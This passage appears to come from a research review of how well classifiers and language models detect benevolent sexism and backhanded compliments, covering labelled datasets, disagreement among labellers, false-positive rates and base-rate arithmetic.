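Some of the original labels look wrong. In one tweet labelled "benevolent", a woman refused to join a protest called A Day Without Women because she was strong and didn't need attention. Samory and colleagues classify this as rejecting feminism, and suspect that the hashtag misled the people who first labelled it.

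But the new labels probably missed some sexist compliments. The same kind of workers labelled 764 questionnaire statements, and their majority vote matched the questionnaires 97% of the time. The 21 exceptions were mostly statements of benevolent sexism towards women or sexism towards men. This fits Barreto and Ellemers' finding that people are slow to recognise benevolent beliefs as sexist. The true share of sexist tweets may therefore be above 27%, though probably well below the 100% that the original labels imply.

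Samory and colleagues also tried a crude detector that flagged any text containing a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress". With the original labels, it separated sexist tweets from the rest with a macro F1 of 0.73. This isn't directly comparable with FastText's 0.87, because the crude detector had two categories instead of three. But a rule that would flag "my mother is a dentist" should have done much worse. It scored this well because the sexist tweets were about women and men, while many of the others weren't.

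Toxicity scores did worst on the tweets. Sexist tweets from the benevolent collection scored lower for toxicity than non-sexist tweets from the hostile one, which contained plenty of rudeness unrelated to gender.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers asked workers to make sexist tweets harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". A simple classifier that had scored around 90% on the unedited tweets fell below 70% when the edited tweets replaced the ordinary non-sexist ones. It had been treating words like "girl" and "man" as signs of sexism, along with "rt", which marks a retweet. Classifiers trained on some edited tweets were more robust and did at least as well on the original tweets.

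The instructions also suggested changing the sentence to "women are usually as smart as men". This is a fair correction because it replaces a claim of inferiority with one of equality, but Chestnut and Markman found that a sentence in this form can leave readers thinking that the group named second is naturally better. A classifier trained on such edits will learn to accept these sentences. That may be right for moderation, but it means the classifier can't be used to find this kind of implicature.

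### Sixty-four backhanded compliments

The next large collection gave sexist compliments their own category. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to detect sexism in 20,000 comments from Reddit and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They sorted the sexist comments into 11 types, including "backhanded gendered compliments", which seem to praise women but belittle them or imply that they are inferior. Some of these compliments value women only for their attractiveness, and others imply that women are naturally frail. The paper's example is "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

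Only 64 of the 3,398 sexist comments in the training set were backhanded compliments, and the test set had just 18. The researchers drew on forums hostile to women and used sexist keywords and toxicity scores to choose many of the comments. These methods would seldom find a friendly remark about a colleague's womanly patience, so the low counts don't show that such compliments are rare in everyday life.

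The best system for sorting sexist comments into the 11 types had a macro F1 of 0.56. Kirk and colleagues don't give an F1 score for each type, but they do report how the ten best systems labelled the backhanded compliments:

| Label the systems chose | Share of backhanded compliments |
|---|---|
| Backhanded compliment | 33% |
| Negative description of women | 20% |
| Stereotype or claim about inborn differences | 17% |
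| Dehumanising or sexually objectifying attack | 13% |
| Casual use of a gendered insult | 9% |
| Any other type | 8% |

A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that an average system labelled about 14 comments as backhanded compliments, about six of them correctly. The test had only 18 examples of this type, so these figures are very uncertain.

This part of the contest was also easier than a moderator's job, because every comment was sexist and the systems only had to choose the type. In a separate part, they had to decide whether a comment was sexist at all. The best macro F1 there was 0.87, but the published results don't break this down by type of sexism. Two of the researchers read 100 comments that all ten leading systems had got wrong and found that backhanded compliments and other positive-sounding remarks were a recurring problem. One was "STEM ain't hard, wamans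 can do it too!", where "too" suggests that women are late arrivals.

### Who decides what is sexist?

A classifier learns from people's labels, so it picks up their definitions and disagreements. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 200 comments to untrained online workers and to 19 women they had trained to label them. The online workers' majority vote was right for nearly all the sexist comments but only 4% of the non-sexist ones, because it labelled almost everything sexist. The trained women's majority vote was right for 96% of all the comments. For the 57 sexist comments, the trained women identified the exact type of sexism 72% of the time, compared with 14% for the online workers.

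Samory and colleagues' workers seem to have erred in the opposite direction, at least for benevolent sexism, so people online don't share one consistent bias. Training, instructions and the mix of texts all affect how people label. Even specialists can struggle with benevolent sexism. The two researchers who labelled parliamentary speeches for it reached an agreement score of only 0.27.

EXIST, a yearly contest that began in 2021, is designed to preserve disagreement among the people who label its data. Its collection has more than 10,000 tweets in English and Spanish. Fritzsche, Felser and Spranger (2025), in *COMFOR at EXIST 2025*, report that 1,065 people labelled the tweets. Each tweet was labelled by six of them, one woman and one man from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over). Contestants can see all six answers.

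People can agree that a tweet involves sexism and still disagree about what kind. In one tweet, a shop worker described a customer who wanted to pay with unusual coins and told her she had plenty of time to go and spend them, "just like any other woman". *NLPDame at EXIST* (Christodoulou, 2025) reproduces the labels that six people gave the tweet. All six agreed that it was related to sexism. Asked to choose from five kinds of sexism, three picked stereotyping and three picked objectification, with one person picking both. Two other kinds got one vote each.

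None of the five categories is specifically for compliments. A remark about delicate flowers would probably count as stereotyping, as would many openly insulting remarks. Even with these broader categories, the best systems in the 2024 contest had an F1 score of only about 0.60. The organisers added memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025, which makes the contest more realistic but still doesn't separate sexist compliments from insults.

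### Do women and men see the same sexism?

*Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Kirkman and Oswald, which found that women were more attuned than men to subtle sexism, and that hostile sexism was easier to identify, especially for men. Whether a compliment is labelled sexist may therefore depend partly on how many of the labellers are women. Kirk and colleagues used only women as labellers, while other teams have used mixed groups.

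Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025), in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, used the EXIST tweets to test whose judgements language models resemble. They asked two small models about each tweet six times, then correlated the share of "yes" answers with the share of people in each demographic group who had answered "yes".

| People who labelled the tweets | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B |
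|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Men | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Aged 18–22 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Aged 23–45 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Aged 46 or over | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Both models matched the women's judgments slightly better than the men's, and the youngest people's slightly worse than those of the other age groups. The correlations are lower for the age groups than for the sexes mainly because each tweet was judged by only two people from each age group but three of each sex, and an average of two opinions is noisier. The small gap between women and men might likewise only mean that the women agreed with one another more, which would make their average less noisy. The correlations also don't show how often women called a tweet sexist when men didn't.

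Telling a model to answer as a woman didn't work well as a way to get a woman's opinion. Llama's answers matched those of the six people best when it was given no role. Gemini did slightly better when told to answer as a woman or a man, with the correlation rising from 0.61 to 0.62. Adding an age and a country lowered the correlation.

### Mild wording and angry replies

*BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection of about 21,000 English and Chinese comments from YouTube and other sites, labels the tone of each sexist comment separately from its target. One label records whether the phrasing is hostile or benevolent, and two others record whether the comment is misogynous and whether it is hostile to men.

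The benevolent label covers sexist compliments, but also remarks that are merely neutral or unemotional. In English, 742 of 6,054 sexist comments had this label, and in Chinese, 978 of 1,691 did, which is more than half. The label doesn't show how many of these were compliments. A program trained to predict it would mainly learn to recognise a calm tone.

Mild wording seems to make misogyny harder to detect. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, missed 20% of the mildly worded misogynous comments in Chinese and 7% of the hostile ones. In English, it missed 9% of the mild comments and 4% of the hostile ones. The English figure for mild comments is weak evidence, though, because the published error rates are consistent with a group of only 22 comments, in which case 9% would be two mistakes.

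Angry wording causes the opposite mistake. People who object to sexism often repeat the sexist remark and swear about it, so their posts can look worse than the remark itself. Dutta and Banducci tested five small open models on tweets about British women MPs. One set came from April 2022, when a newspaper reported a claim that Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister. People condemning the story would have found it hard to avoid repeating the detail about her legs.

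The models had to label each tweet as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. They labelled far too many tweets as sexist and often mislabelled tweets that opposed sexism. The best macro F1 was about 54%. Some of the errors may come from the human labels. When three people disagreed about a tweet, Dutta and Banducci used the least popular label, to avoid losing minority views. If two people chose "neither" and one chose "sexist", the tweet counted as sexist, and a model's answer of "neither" counted as an error.

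The contest systems in Kirk and colleagues' study also flagged posts that opposed sexism, so that unusual rule isn't the only cause of the problem. A post that says "'smart for a girl' is not a compliment" contains every word of the insult it rejects.

Definitions can make this worse. In EXIST, "yes" means that a tweet is related to sexism, which includes reporting or condemning it. Fritzsche and colleagues counted 1,080 of the 2,697 "yes" tweets in their training data as reports or criticism rather than sexist remarks. This definition helps find conversations about sexism, but a moderator who used the same program to delete posts would remove the shop worker's complaint without stopping the customer from repeating the remark. Luo and colleagues instead label discussions of inequality as non-sexist, so a program trained on one collection would often be marked wrong on the other.

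### Are language models better detectors?

A developer can now describe benevolent sexism to a language model and prompt it to find examples, instead of collecting thousands of labelled posts. This saves work, but a model that detects more sexism may also flag text that isn't sexist.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, compared methods of detecting bias on 46,781 English texts from 12 collections. The biased texts included hate speech and stereotypes about sex, race, religion and other characteristics. General-purpose models given instructions, with or without examples, flagged 53% to 78% of the unbiased texts as biased. Smaller models trained for the task did better. The one with the highest F1 score missed about 5% of the biased texts and flagged about 23% of the unbiased ones.

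Those false alarm rates are higher than they would be for everyday text, because many of the unbiased examples mention a group or describe other people's prejudice. In one of them, the writer complains that people take every black person for a criminal. But a search for sexist compliments will involve similarly difficult cases, since ordinary compliments to women also mention women.

The study also tested Llama Guard 3, a model that can screen messages to and from a chatbot. Its F1 score was about 0.90 on a collection of hateful posts, but only 0.36 on StereoSet, where a sentiment classifier had rated more than half of the stereotypes positive.

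The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of the parliamentary speeches that researchers had labelled sexist. Before testing a newer model, people would still need to agree on which compliments are sexist.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 sentence in 100 is a sexist compliment, and that a detector finds 69% of them, like Jha and Mamidi's word-based program, but wrongly flags 1% of all other sentences. Most of the sentences it flags would then be false alarms. The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption for this example.

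In 10,000 sentences, 100 are sexist compliments, and the detector finds 69 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900 sentences, so 69 of its 168 flags, or 41%, are correct.

The table shows what happens when one or more of the assumptions change. The last row uses the error rates of Majumdar and colleagues' best trained model, although those rates are for social bias in general.

| Change | Sexist compliments in 10,000 sentences | Found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
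|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 69 | 99 | 41% |
| The detector finds all of them | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| It wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 1% | 100 | 69 | 20 | 78% |
| Sexist compliments are ten times rarer | 10 | 7 | 100 | 6% |
| It finds 95% and wrongly flags 22.5% | 100 | 95 | 2,228 | 4% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than finding the compliments that the detector misses. The 0.2% in the third row is roughly the rate at which Jha and Mamidi's program wrongly flagged other tweets as benevolent, judging from its precision and the mix of tweets. That rate is excellent, but few of those other tweets were compliments, so it would probably be much higher on a page of birthday messages to women.

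Whether 41% is good enough depends on how the flagged sentences are used. The classifier would be a poor basis for deleting posts automatically, because 99 non-sexist sentences would be removed along with 69 sexist ones. But it would be useful to a researcher looking for examples, who would find 69 sexist compliments in the 168 flagged sentences, compared with one or two in 168 sentences chosen at random.

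### From posts to generated text

The detectors trained on social media posts may do badly on letters and stories written by language models. Posts contain slang, hashtags and insults that a detector can learn to rely on, and a chatbot's reference letter usually has none of them. None of the studies above trained a detector on posts alone and then tested it on text written by language models, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy it would lose.

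The closest evidence comes from Samory and colleagues, who tested classifiers on the questionnaire statements. These are polite, complete sentences, and in that respect they resemble generated text more than tweets do. Classifiers did poorly partly because the statements are hard to classify. Even training on other statements from the same questionnaires gave a macro F1 of only 72%. The next highest score, 63%, came from a classifier whose mixed training data also included some of the statements, so it is a less fair test than one trained without any. A simple classifier trained on Jha and Mamidi's original labels scored only 42%.

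Majumdar and colleagues included some machine-written text from a collection called ToxiGen. Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.84 on it, and their best trained model had 0.83. But ToxiGen consists of often toxic statements about social groups, not reference letters, and the trained model had been trained on other examples from it. So these scores don't show that a detector trained on posts would recognise a stereotype in a chatbot's praise.

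A better test would use sentences from generated letters and stories, including plenty of ordinary compliments. Women and men of different ages would label them, and the researchers would report how often each group disagreed. They could also report separately how often the classifier mistook ordinary compliments for sexist ones, which Jha and Mamidi's comparison tweets couldn't show.

Even a detector that passed this test would miss patterns that appear only across many letters, which word-frequency tests are designed to find. It would still help catch the occasional letter that calls an applicant "remarkably logical for a woman".
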